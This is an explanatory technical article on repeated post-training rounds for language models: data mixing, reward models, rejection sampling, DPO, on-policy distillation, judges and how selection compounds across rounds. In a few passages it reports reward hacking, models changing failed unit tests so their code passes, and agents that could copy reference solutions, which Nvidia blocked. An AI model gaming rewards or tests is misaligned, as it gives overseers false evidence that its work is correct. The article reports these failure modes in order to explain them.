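# Repeated post-training rounds with model-generated data: setting the data mix and tracking how risks accumulate

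## What happens in one round and why rounds are repeated

In pre-training, developers adjust a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large general corpus. The model does not yet reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training, and it turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, writes working code and declines some requests.

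Developers of leading models rarely do post-training in one pass. They train a model, use it to write much of the material for the next one, and train again, so later versions get many of their abilities and some of their faults from earlier ones. A round is one full cycle of generating data, selecting it, training on it and evaluating the result. The generator is the model that writes the candidate examples, and the judge is the person, program or other model that scores them. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training.

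### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen example answers. It uses the same next-token objective as pre-training, but developers count only errors on the answer, so the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them. People wrote most of the early examples, but by the time of Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), other models generated most of the post-training data.

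Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a judge has marked the better one. While building Llama 2, Meta checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as those annotators had written (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). It stopped commissioning written answers at 27,540 and moved its annotation effort towards comparisons, collecting more than 1.4 million.

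A reward model turns comparisons into a score for any single answer. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a number $r$, and train it to score the preferred answer $y_c$ to a prompt $x$ above the rejected answer $y_r$. The standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores get even odds of being the one a person would prefer. A lead of two points corresponds to odds of about 88%.

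Rejection sampling draws several answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest as an SFT example. This is the simplest explanation of how a model can improve by training on its own text: the best of thirty answers is usually better than a typical one, and training on the best ones moves the typical answer towards them. Touvron and colleagues plotted the best and median reward model scores among up to 100 answers, and the gap widened as they drew more. However, the reward model's score is only a stand-in for quality.

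Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. A constant, $\beta$, controls how closely the model stays to that copy.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers during training, a judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. When the judge is a reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty from its score:

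$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current model $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, the model at the start of RL. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores from the reward model but low scores from people. They also saw that RL and rejection sampling are more similar than they appear. Within one round, rejection sampling takes all its answers from a fixed model, while RL takes each new batch from a model that has just been updated. Over several rounds, rejection sampling also draws from a changing model, but the model changes in larger steps.

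### One round of Llama 3

Llama 3 is an old model by now, but Meta documented its rounds unusually well. Each had six steps and an evaluation.

1. Annotators hold conversations with the models and, at each turn, compare two answers from two different models. They record how strongly they prefer the winner on a four-level scale and sometimes edit it to improve it further. Training uses only the pairs in the top two levels.
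2. The team trains a reward model on all the preference data it has so far, including that of earlier rounds.
3. For each prompt, a chat model writes several answers, typically between 10 and 30, and the reward model picks the best. The generator is usually the strongest checkpoint of the previous round, or the strongest one for a particular skill such as coding.
4. The team combines the winners with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated material, and fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the result. For the largest models this SFT run takes 8,500 to 9,000 steps.
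5. DPO adjusts the fine-tuned model, mainly on the newest preference pairs.
6. The team averages the weights of models from runs with different data or settings. It does this for reward models as well as for the SFT and DPO models.

Steps 2 and 5 use the same comparisons differently. The reward model trains on every batch, while DPO trains mostly on the latest ones, because their answers came from the best recent models and so resemble what the current model would write.

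The team then tests the model on a wide range of benchmarks and adjusts the data mix, the share of training that each source or type of example receives. It also asks annotators for more complex prompts in the areas where the model lags. The new model then generates data for the next round. Meta ran six rounds. Llama 2 had gone through five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). The early versions used only rejection sampling, and after V4 the team added RL on top.

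### Why teams repeat the cycle

Rounds are repeated partly for logistical reasons. Annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches, weekly in the case of Llama 2, and a team can train on each batch once it arrives. In a 2024 post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert thought that preference training was done in rounds mostly for practical reasons like this one. The other practical reason in the post was that small runs reduce risk, because a team can see early whether it is on track. A minor example comes from Llama 3, whose team noticed in the early rounds that the data had too many emojis and exclamation marks, and wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. With a single large run, the team might have found the problem only in the finished model.

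Fresh comparisons would be needed even if deliveries were faster, because a reward model learns to rank answers that earlier models wrote. Training then changes the model's answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its own training data. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can fall quickly when this happens. Further training makes the problem worse by pushing the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. The team therefore collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before training each new version.

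If a prompt is so hard that all thirty answers are wrong, the judge has no good answer to select. A stronger generator gets some of them right, which makes the prompt usable. This is why Meta could raise the complexity of its prompts as Llama 3 improved, and why later versions would have learned less from a fixed set of prompts.

None of this determines how many rounds to run. In his post, Lambert counts six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron-4, and says that nobody knew whether there was a limit. Because these counts only show what teams did, they are weak evidence that the last round in each case was worth running.

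### What one round passes to the next

A round can pass weights, data or a judge to the next round. Teams can pass along some of these without the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

When a round starts from the weights of the previous round's checkpoint, the new model keeps what the old one learned, along with its accidental changes. Meta largely avoided this with Llama 2 and Llama 3 by going back to the pre-trained model for each new version. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an Alibaba agent that operates computers through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each model's failures guide the choice of new examples and tasks, but every SFT run restarts from the same earlier checkpoint.

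A new model that trains on answers written by an older model can learn in one run what its predecessors took several rounds to learn. Those answers also pass on errors that the judge missed and features that it had no reason to penalise, such as a favourite phrase. Restarting from old weights does not prevent this, because the transfer happens through the data.

The judge is the easiest of the three to overlook. Llama 3's reward model learned from comparisons between the outputs of earlier versions, which also graded code for correctness and style. Making the judge more accurate improves selection in every later round, but a bias in the judge, say towards long answers, pushes every round in the same direction, even if the team discards both the weights and the old data each time.

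All three routes can run through a single model. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. The teacher writes the problems for the next round, checks them, and supplies the targets for each token of the student's answers. Both models' weights carry over between rounds. The method relies on averaging to filter out changes that do not persist across many training batches. This should remove noise, but a persistent error would get through as easily as an improvement.

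### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The biggest change has been in how answers are scored. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical result matches the reference or whether code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum2's developers chose this method because they had a programmatic check for every RL prompt, so they did not need to train a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates.

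The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model in 2025. By Lambert's account, the developers began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning examples from an earlier RL checkpoint, then ran RL on reasoning problems until training converged. They used rejection sampling on the resulting model to build a new SFT set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second RL stage that mixed checkable problems with general preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes this as the usual sequence of SFT and RL run twice, with each stage supplying material for the next. The process still involved generating data, selecting from it and training on it, but the balance shifted towards RL and tasks with a definite answer.

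Recipes have also shifted, as Lambert describes it, from depth (many successive versions of one model) to breadth (many specialists that a team combines at the end). Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) was the first to document a now popular way of combining them, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject judges each token by comparing the probability it assigns to the token with the student's. In *Motif 3* (2026), which used seven specialists, the developers switched off the pass-or-fail checks at this stage, so the specialists' probabilities were the only signal.

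Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used repeated rounds of distillation, with more than ten specialist teachers in total. After the first distillation, the team trained additional teachers starting from the improved student, then distilled again using both the new and earlier teachers. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the student scored 44.5 after RL, 50.8 after the first distillation and 54.0 after the second. Unlike Llama 3, this scheme deliberately passes weights from one round to the next.

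*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a shorter process. For their largest model, the developers trained five RL specialists from one checkpoint, merged their weights in a few minutes, evaluated the merged model to find its remaining gaps, and used a final stage of SFT to fill them. SFT accounted for 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training, so at least by that measure, RL has not displaced imitation.

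The loop is also becoming cheaper to run without people. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small model whose developers had AI agents run the loop, so they no longer had to wait for an annotation company between rounds. A main agent manages training and evaluation. Its helper agents sort the failures into categories, set quotas for new examples, and write those examples without access to the original test questions.

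Checkable rewards cover only part of what developers want from an assistant, so Xiaomi's team still used a language model to grade answers for helpfulness and safety against written criteria. Nvidia put its chat specialist through several iterations of RLHF, looking for weaknesses after each one and collecting data to address them, much as Meta had done. The staleness problem returned in a new form. As the models grew more capable, they increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller. Nvidia responded by building a larger judge from Ultra's own SFT checkpoint, which ties the judge more closely to the model it grades.

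Programs that grade answers can also reward cheating. For its software tasks, Nvidia deleted the later history of each code repository and blocked the commands that could download it again, because an agent could otherwise have passed the tests by copying the reference solution.

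## Choosing the model that generates the next data

The default generator is the best checkpoint from the previous round. The team already has it, and its answers resemble what the next model would write anyway. There are four alternatives, and teams often combine them:

- A specialist has had extra training in one skill, such as coding. It writes better answers in that area and may be worse elsewhere.
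- A larger model can show a smaller one solutions that the smaller one would rarely find by itself.
- An outside model gives a team good data before it has a good model of its own, if the licence allows this. It can also pass on traits that nobody chose.
- Several generators together produce more varied answers. This matters most for preference data, because a comparison between two nearly identical answers teaches little.

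### Nemotron-4: an outside model, then its own successor

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company changed generators between rounds. Nvidia began post-training while pre-training was still running, so at first it had no assistant of its own to write the data. It used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, to write both prompts and answers. Nvidia then trained an intermediate checkpoint of its 340-billion-parameter base model on this data. The resulting model, 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, outperformed Mixtral and generated the data that Nvidia used to train a later base checkpoint in the second iteration.

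More than 98% of the SFT and preference data was synthetic. People contributed about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half as comparisons.

Nvidia also used different generators for different purposes. In the SFT dialogues, one model played both the user and the assistant. For preference data, the team drew answers from several randomly chosen intermediate models for variety. It then added harder comparisons in which every answer came from its best model so far.

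Nvidia concluded that the teacher's ability does not limit the student's. The student outperformed its teacher, Mixtral, but it was also far larger, and its base checkpoint already beat Mixtral's base model. The student may have learned mainly how an assistant responds from Mixtral's answers and gained most of its ability in pre-training.

The second iteration is harder to interpret. Let $S(b,d)$ be the score of base checkpoint $b$ after training on dataset $d$. The improvement from the first iteration to the second has two parts:

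$$S(b_2,d_2)-S(b_1,d_1)=\big[S(b_2,d_1)-S(b_1,d_1)\big]+\big[S(b_2,d_2)-S(b_2,d_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from a better base model, and the second is the gain from better data. Separating them requires $S(b_2,d_1)$, the score of the newer base model after training on Mixtral's data. Nvidia states that each factor matters when the other stays fixed, but gives no scores for that comparison. The judge also changed. Early preference sets used a language model, and later ones used a reward model that was much better at ranking closely matched answers. A team with a finished base model would get only the gain from better data, so it should expect less from copying this sequence.

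### Can a model learn from its own answers?

Meta's coding experiments with Llama 3 come closer to isolating the generator's effect. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model. In Meta's first experiments, training the 405B model, the largest of the three, on its own answers did not help and sometimes made it worse.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a model $\pi_\theta$ answers a prompt $x$ and then trains on its answer $y$. SFT changes the weights in the direction that makes $y$ more probable. Averaged over all the answers the model might write, these changes cancel out:

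$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers already produces them at the frequencies found in the data, so a finite sample adds mostly noise. A larger model's answers have different frequencies, so training on them moves the model in a consistent direction. Keeping only the model's own answers that pass a test also does this, because the average update then follows $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{pass}\mid x)$, the direction that makes passing more likely. This argument assumes that training continues from the generator's weights, which Meta did not do, but it explains why adding a check can matter more than adding examples.

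Meta added a step that checked the code by running it. Llama 3 wrote solutions to a wide range of programming problems. Meta put each solution through a parser and a linter (a program that looks for common mistakes), then ran it against unit tests that the model had also written. When a solution failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the SFT data, about a million in all. Roughly 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The model could respond to a failed test by changing the test, so passing was only approximate evidence that the code was right.

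*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement from fine-tuning a model on its own untested solutions. The Apple team sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems and trained the same model on them. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. All six models in the study improved, though some by only two or three points.

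This does not contradict the calculation, because the samples did not follow the model's ordinary probabilities. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes the probability $p(v)$ of each token $v$ to

$$p_T(v)\propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable, while a temperature below 1 favours the most likely ones. The team also used truncation, which removes the least likely tokens. According to Zhang and colleagues, training on these samples suppresses stray tokens at points in a program where only one token is correct, and keeps useful alternatives at points where several approaches would work. Adjusting the original model's temperature at test time could not do both, and the best score this achieved was 43.5%.

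A stress test used outputs sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation. The model trained on these outputs reached 48.1%, even though about 62% of them contained no usable code. Correct solutions were therefore probably not the main source of the gain.

It is unclear why Meta saw no such benefit, since it published neither the scores nor the sampling settings of its failed experiments. The Apple models were also much smaller, with at most 30 billion parameters, and had already been through post-training. I don't think the two results make checks optional. Training on unchecked samples can improve a model's probabilities, but the samples contain no information about which solution is right. A second or third round of this training would probably bring smaller improvements.

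### How many answers, and at what temperature

Llama 3's generator usually wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being right, ten answers have a 40% chance of including a right one, and thirty have a 79% chance. The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of answers, but each extra answer adds less to the chance of getting a right one. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, settled on eight answers per question as a compromise, which gave it about 583,000 verified examples.

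The answers are only useful as a set if they differ, which depends on temperature. A temperature that gives varied answers in one round can give near-copies in the next. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature for Llama 2 changed during training, so they had to keep retuning it. After RL, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 answers.

When generating multilingual data for Llama 3, Meta picked sampling temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds. High temperatures produced more creative answers, but some of them switched language for no reason, so Meta fixed the temperature at 0.6 for the final round.

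The right sampling setting also depends on how the answers will be used. Nvidia generated its SFT dialogues with greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable token. This is fine when only one answer is needed, but it makes rejection sampling pointless because every attempt is the same. Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use, where it saw no gain on its benchmarks.

### Specialists as generators

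Meta built Llama 3's code expert by branching off the main pre-training run and training the branch on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. After its own post-training, the expert generated responses to the coding prompts in rejection sampling, and annotators used it to produce better code data in later rounds. Meta also branched off a multilingual expert, trained it further on data that was 90% multilingual, and used it to help collect annotations in languages other than English until the main model finished pre-training.

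A model can sometimes generate training data for a skill it lacks. Few people will read a very long document to write questions about it, so Meta split long documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and used an earlier Llama 3 model to write questions and answers about individual chunks. Meta then trained the new model on these questions and answers with the whole document in its context. To produce summaries, a model limited to 8,000 tokens summarised the chunks and then summarised those summaries.

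Since 2025, the typical specialist has been a model trained with RL on tasks that a program can check. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models, some as small as 1.5 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had curated with R1. The review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these models beat the small models DeepSeek tried training directly with RL. Like the results from Meta's 8B and 70B models, this supports the conclusion that when a capable larger model is available, a small model is often better off learning from it than from its own attempts alone.

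RL also produces a lot of text. *REGEN* (2026) proposes keeping the answers that specialist models generate during their RL runs and training one general model on them, so that nobody has to run the specialists again.

### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

A model's benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to how well other models will learn from its data. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that student models trained on data from QwQ-32B scored 1.9% higher on code and 2.6% higher on maths than those trained on data from DeepSeek-R1. Yet R1 was the stronger model on average, and it led QwQ-32B by 23% on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

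*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the reverse. It compared QwQ-32B with two versions of R1 as teachers, using prompts from an OpenThoughts dataset. The newer R1 produced the best student, followed by the older R1 and then QwQ-32B, so the use of a newer R1 does not explain the disagreement. The reason may be that the two projects trained different students, in which case no ranking of teachers holds for every student.

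A team can find out which teacher best suits its own model by training a student on each teacher's data, but this takes a lot of compute. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a faster method. Each candidate teacher explains 1,000 maths problems in its own words, and the teachers are ranked by the student's loss on the first 100 tokens, which measures how unfamiliar their writing is to the student. Loss on the opening of the teacher's actual solutions did not work for ranking, because it did not correlate with the student's accuracy after fine-tuning.

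### When the student writes and the specialists grade

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the data itself and the specialists only grade it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give the most detailed test of the multi-teacher version that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. It has three stages:

1. SFT on a broad set of data produces a shared checkpoint.
2. Copies of that checkpoint become specialists through separate RL runs, one per subject.
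3. A fresh copy becomes the student, and each specialist grades its answers in one subject.

In the simplest version, the training signal for token $y_t$ of the student's answer is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

Training makes the token more probable when $A_t$ is positive and less probable when it is negative. The student gets feedback on every token it writes, including its mistakes, whereas SFT on a specialist's answers does not train it to recover from those mistakes.

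The team compared this with five other ways of combining specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering. All started from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B checkpoint. On the scale below, 0 is the checkpoint's score and 1 matches the specialists.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student's own answers, scored by specialists | 0.937 |
| One RL run on all subjects together | 0.882 |
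| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| RL on one subject after another | 0.775 |
| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

SFT on the specialists' answers slightly outperformed the specialist on instruction following but closed only 65% of the gap on software engineering. Distillation needed far fewer samples than joint RL (about 25,000 versus more than 150,000 for instruction following), but this comparison excludes the RL runs that produced the teachers.

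Ma and colleagues also replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The specialist had raised the student's scores on two years of the American competition AIME by 6 and 11 points. With the stronger teacher, one score did not change and the other fell by 3 points. By the measure that training minimises, the student's token probabilities were initially about five times as far from the stronger teacher's as from the specialist's. A variant that compared the two models on the teacher's 64 most probable tokens collapsed, with maths scores below 1%.

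The mismatch in training history was probably a bigger obstacle than the difference in size. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B, and the student reached 99% of its teacher's score on the kinds of problems it trained on. Those are two released models from the same family, whereas the student in the Xiaomi experiment had learned from other models' data.

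The specialists can also be updated. In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student, then distilled again. The average score rose from 0.937 to 0.986. This was one extra round on one model, but it shows that RL could still improve the model after the first round.

Several developers now use variants of this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced a joint RL stage with distillation from more than ten teachers, some trained for different amounts of reasoning. DeepSeek compared probabilities over the entire vocabulary because scoring only the sampled token made its training unstable. Ma and colleagues did not see this instability when teacher and student shared a checkpoint. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trained experts in seven areas before combining them, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) first merges several SFT models to create the student.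 In *Intern-Med* (2026), a medical model, a final stage of training on general data restores abilities lost in the merger.

Sending every prompt to the specialist for its subject misses some correct answers from other specialists. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026), the matching specialist was correct on only 52.9% of training samples, while at least one specialist was correct on 65.7%. The paper's method therefore checks each specialist's answer and learns only from those that got the problem right.

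### What distillation leaves behind

A student can match its teachers on the training subjects and still get worse elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of tasks, but on harder problems outside the training range they scored 2–16% below the model they had started from. The drop was smallest with Qwen3-32B as teacher, but it persisted even though that teacher was better than the student on most of the harder problems. A strong generator passes on little about problems that the prompts don't cover. In these experiments, the drop disappeared only when the team improved both the teacher and the prompts' coverage.

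SFT on a large teacher's answers can weaken a student's other abilities more than on-policy distillation does. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares the two methods with 8B teachers and a 1.7B student. On agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance and on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. Outside those tasks, the SFT student lost 14.8 points and the distilled student lost 3.3. With 1.7B teachers, both methods came close to the teachers, and the SFT student lost only 5.4 points on other tasks. SFT on a large teacher's answers may be the better choice for a narrow product, but the losses on other tasks are harder to accept in a general assistant that will go through more rounds.

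### Starting from nothing but topic names

*On-Policy Self-Training* takes the self-generated approach furthest. The model receives only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes both the problems and the worked solutions. The student attempts each problem without seeing the solution, and a teacher that can see it grades the attempt.

A method that gives the teacher a self-generated solution as a hint raised the small model Gemma 4 E2B from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. SFT on the same kind of data reached only 38.3%, and RL that rewarded agreement with the generated answers reached 37.3%. The hint method did better because the teacher can partly ignore the generated solution, while SFT trains the model to copy it, mistakes included. When the researchers turned off their filters and made 75% of the generated answers wrong, the hint method lost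 1.9 points and SFT lost 5.7.

The 10-point gain applies when the model answers immediately. When the model could reason first, its MMLU score was already 69.9% and rose to only 71.1%, so much of the larger gain may come from the model learning to answer directly what it could already work out. With reasoning on, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose more, from 72.7% to 80.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the method can only amplify knowledge already in the model, and that an error the model makes consistently will pass its own checks.

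## Selecting which generated answers to keep

A judge that depends less on the generator can catch some mistakes that the generator's own checks miss. But the most independent judges work for the fewest kinds of prompt, so most teams use several judges.

### Judges, from most to least independent

Checks that use a program or an answer key depend least on the model that generated the answers. Nvidia used them wherever it could for Nemotron-4's preference pairs, comparing maths answers with known solutions and using a Python program to test whether answers followed formatting instructions. These checks are exact, but they cover only a narrow property. A maths solution can reach the right number through faulty steps, so Meta also trained reward models to score the individual steps of Llama 3's solutions and removed solutions with errors. A program check is also much less independent when the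 generator writes the tests, as it did for Llama 3's synthetic code.

Human raters can judge almost any answer, and their mistakes have little to do with the generator's. But human raters are slow and expensive, and their preferences about length can affect their ratings. Nvidia got better results in its human evaluation of the finished Nemotron-4 by asking about length separately.

A reward model imitates human preferences and costs much less than human raters. Developers often build it from the same base model as the generator, so the two may share gaps in knowledge. Nvidia's reward model scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then combined the scores in a weighted sum. Nvidia found that this separated helpful answers from merely long ones better than a model trained only to pick the better answer.

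A language-model judge follows written grading instructions, so a team can add a criterion without collecting new comparisons. The order of the answers can bias such judges, so Nvidia ran its judge twice on each pair, with the order reversed the second time, and kept only the pairs that got the same verdict both times.

The model that generated the answers is their least independent judge. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer. The candidate that the model rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than when the model wrote a single answer.

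A model judges its own answers better when it does more than consult its own probabilities. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B got worse on two versions of LiveCodeBench after training on its own unfiltered answers, but improved after training on answers it had verified. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes asking the model to judge each answer many times and accepting a verdict only when a large enough majority agrees. Raising the required majority made the verdicts more accurate. *On-Policy Self-Training* has the model reword each problem and solve it again, and drops the problem if the answer changes. It also drops problems that the student always gets right, because training on them would add little.

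A program cannot easily test an explanation of code, so Meta had Llama 3 explain an existing piece of code, rebuild the code from the explanation alone, and grade the result against the original. The original code gave the model an outside reference for its grading.

A judge can be useful even if it is worse at the task than the model it judges. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B both to write tool-use examples for an 8B student and to settle disagreements between the student's answers and the examples' labels. When Qwen3-32B judged the student's answer correct, that answer replaced the label. Without this step, accuracy after the second round was 71.3% instead of 73.0%, barely above the first round's 71.2%. The final student scored 74.9%, while Qwen3-32B scored 69.3%. Qwen3-32B only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than writing a correct one.

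### What repeated selection does

Suppose a team keeps the best of $K$ answers to each prompt, and the next model reproduces the distribution of those winners exactly. Let $u$ be an answer's rank among the first model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of $K$ answers ranks below $u$ only if all $K$ of them do, which has probability $u^K$. In the next round, each answer already follows that distribution, so the probability for the best of $K$ is $(u^K)^K=u^{K^2}$. After $r$ rounds it is

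$$P(\text{rank}\le u)=u^{K^r}$$

This is also the distribution of the best of $N=K^r$ answers from the first model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity by repeatedly training a model to imitate the best of a small number of its own answers, such as two. Imitating the best of a very large number directly would take a lot of compute and be unstable.

The divergence from the first model follows from the density of $u$, which was 1 at the start and is now $Nu^{N-1}$:

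$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}=r\ln K-1+K^{-r}$$

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The chance that the judge prefers a new answer to one from the first model is $N/(N+1)$. For $K=10$:

| Rounds | Equivalent number of draws | Divergence (nats) | Win rate against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
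| 2 | 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 99.9999% |

By this measure, nearly all the benefit comes in the first two rounds. The other four add less than one percentage point to the win rate but 9.2 nats to the divergence. Scores may still rise in those rounds, but the model is then being trained towards answers that the first model would have written about once in a million attempts. Few judges have been useful on answers that rare, and Sessa and colleagues warn that selecting from too many answers eventually over-optimises the reward.

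The calculation assumes one unchanged judge, the same prompts throughout, no tied scores and exact imitation. It also assumes that the model rarely writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is otherwise only an upper bound. If a prompt has just two possible answers, each equally likely, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the team draws. With a million draws, the paper's result guarantees that the formula is accurate if every answer has a probability far below one in a trillion, which is realistic for an essay but not for a one-word reply.

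Ties matter most for pass-or-fail checks. If 10% of answers pass and the next model reproduces only those, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. All of that model's answers pass, so further rounds with the same check and prompts change nothing. Rounds that use a numerical score have no such stopping point, because some answers always score higher than others.

Retraining the judge weakens the compounding. In the extreme case, each round's judge ranks answers independently of the earlier judges. Six rounds then give 6 × 1.40 = 8.4 nats, and the median answer is in the top 7% according to each judge, compared with the top millionth under one fixed judge. Real reward models learn from overlapping data, so their effect probably lies between these two cases.

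*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer form of selection, in which a higher score makes an answer more likely to be kept but does not guarantee it. When the model trains only on the selected answers, the average reward approaches its maximum and the differences in reward between answers disappear. When every round also includes reference data, the average reward still rises above its starting level, and the model's divergence from the reference data stays bounded.

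Suppose half of each round's data is unselected answers from the first model, and the other half is best-of-ten answers from the latest model. Every answer then keeps at least half its original probability, so mixing protects ordinary answers well. But it only slows the concentration on the very best answers, which become about 17,600 times as likely after six rounds, compared with a million times without mixing.

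The 12.8 nats figure is not an estimate for Llama 3, because Meta retrained the reward model, changed the prompts, added other data and restarted from the pre-trained weights each round. Llama 3 did go through six rounds, and Meta often drew ten or more answers per prompt.

### Llama 3's filters and the missing hard prompts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta filtered its SFT data using two quality scores, in addition to rejection sampling. An example counted as good if its reward model score was in the top quartile or if a Llama 3 checkpoint gave it full marks. The checkpoint rated general English data on a three-point scale (accuracy, instruction following and tone) and code on a two-point scale (bugs and the user's intention). The two scores often conflicted. Meta kept an example if it was good by either score, because this recovered the most good examples in an internal test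 set.

That rule favours recall, the share of good answers that a filter keeps, over precision, the share of kept answers that are good. It makes sense if the judges recognise different merits, but it also keeps any bad answer that even one judge wrongly accepts.

Meta also scored examples for difficulty, partly by having a model count the separate intentions in each prompt. Meta then grouped similar dialogues, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down the list, keeping only dialogues that differed enough from those already kept. Easy examples with perfect quality scores therefore did not automatically displace harder ones.

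Meta needed another filter for code because many answers to coding prompts mix prose with code fragments or pseudo-code, so Meta could not simply run them. Earlier versions of Llama 3 marked each answer pass or fail on correctness and on style, and Meta kept only the answers that passed both. Benchmark results fell because the filter had mostly removed difficult prompts, whose answers were more likely to contain flaws. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which gave the best results.

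Revision also corrected the roughly 20% of synthetic code solutions that were wrong at first. Dropping them would have been simpler but would have removed problems that the model could solve on a second attempt.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines this trade-off mathematically for linear regression. The judge's threshold affects how much error the accepted answers contain, how many there are and how wide a range of questions they cover. A team that monitors only the error can make its model worse by making the filter stricter.

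### Nemotron-4's change of judge

In early iterations, Nvidia used a language-model judge for prompts without a checkable answer. It then compared this judge with its reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. On the Chat-Hard category, where the answers are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nvidia switched to the reward model for later datasets and also used it to remove SFT dialogues that scored below a threshold.

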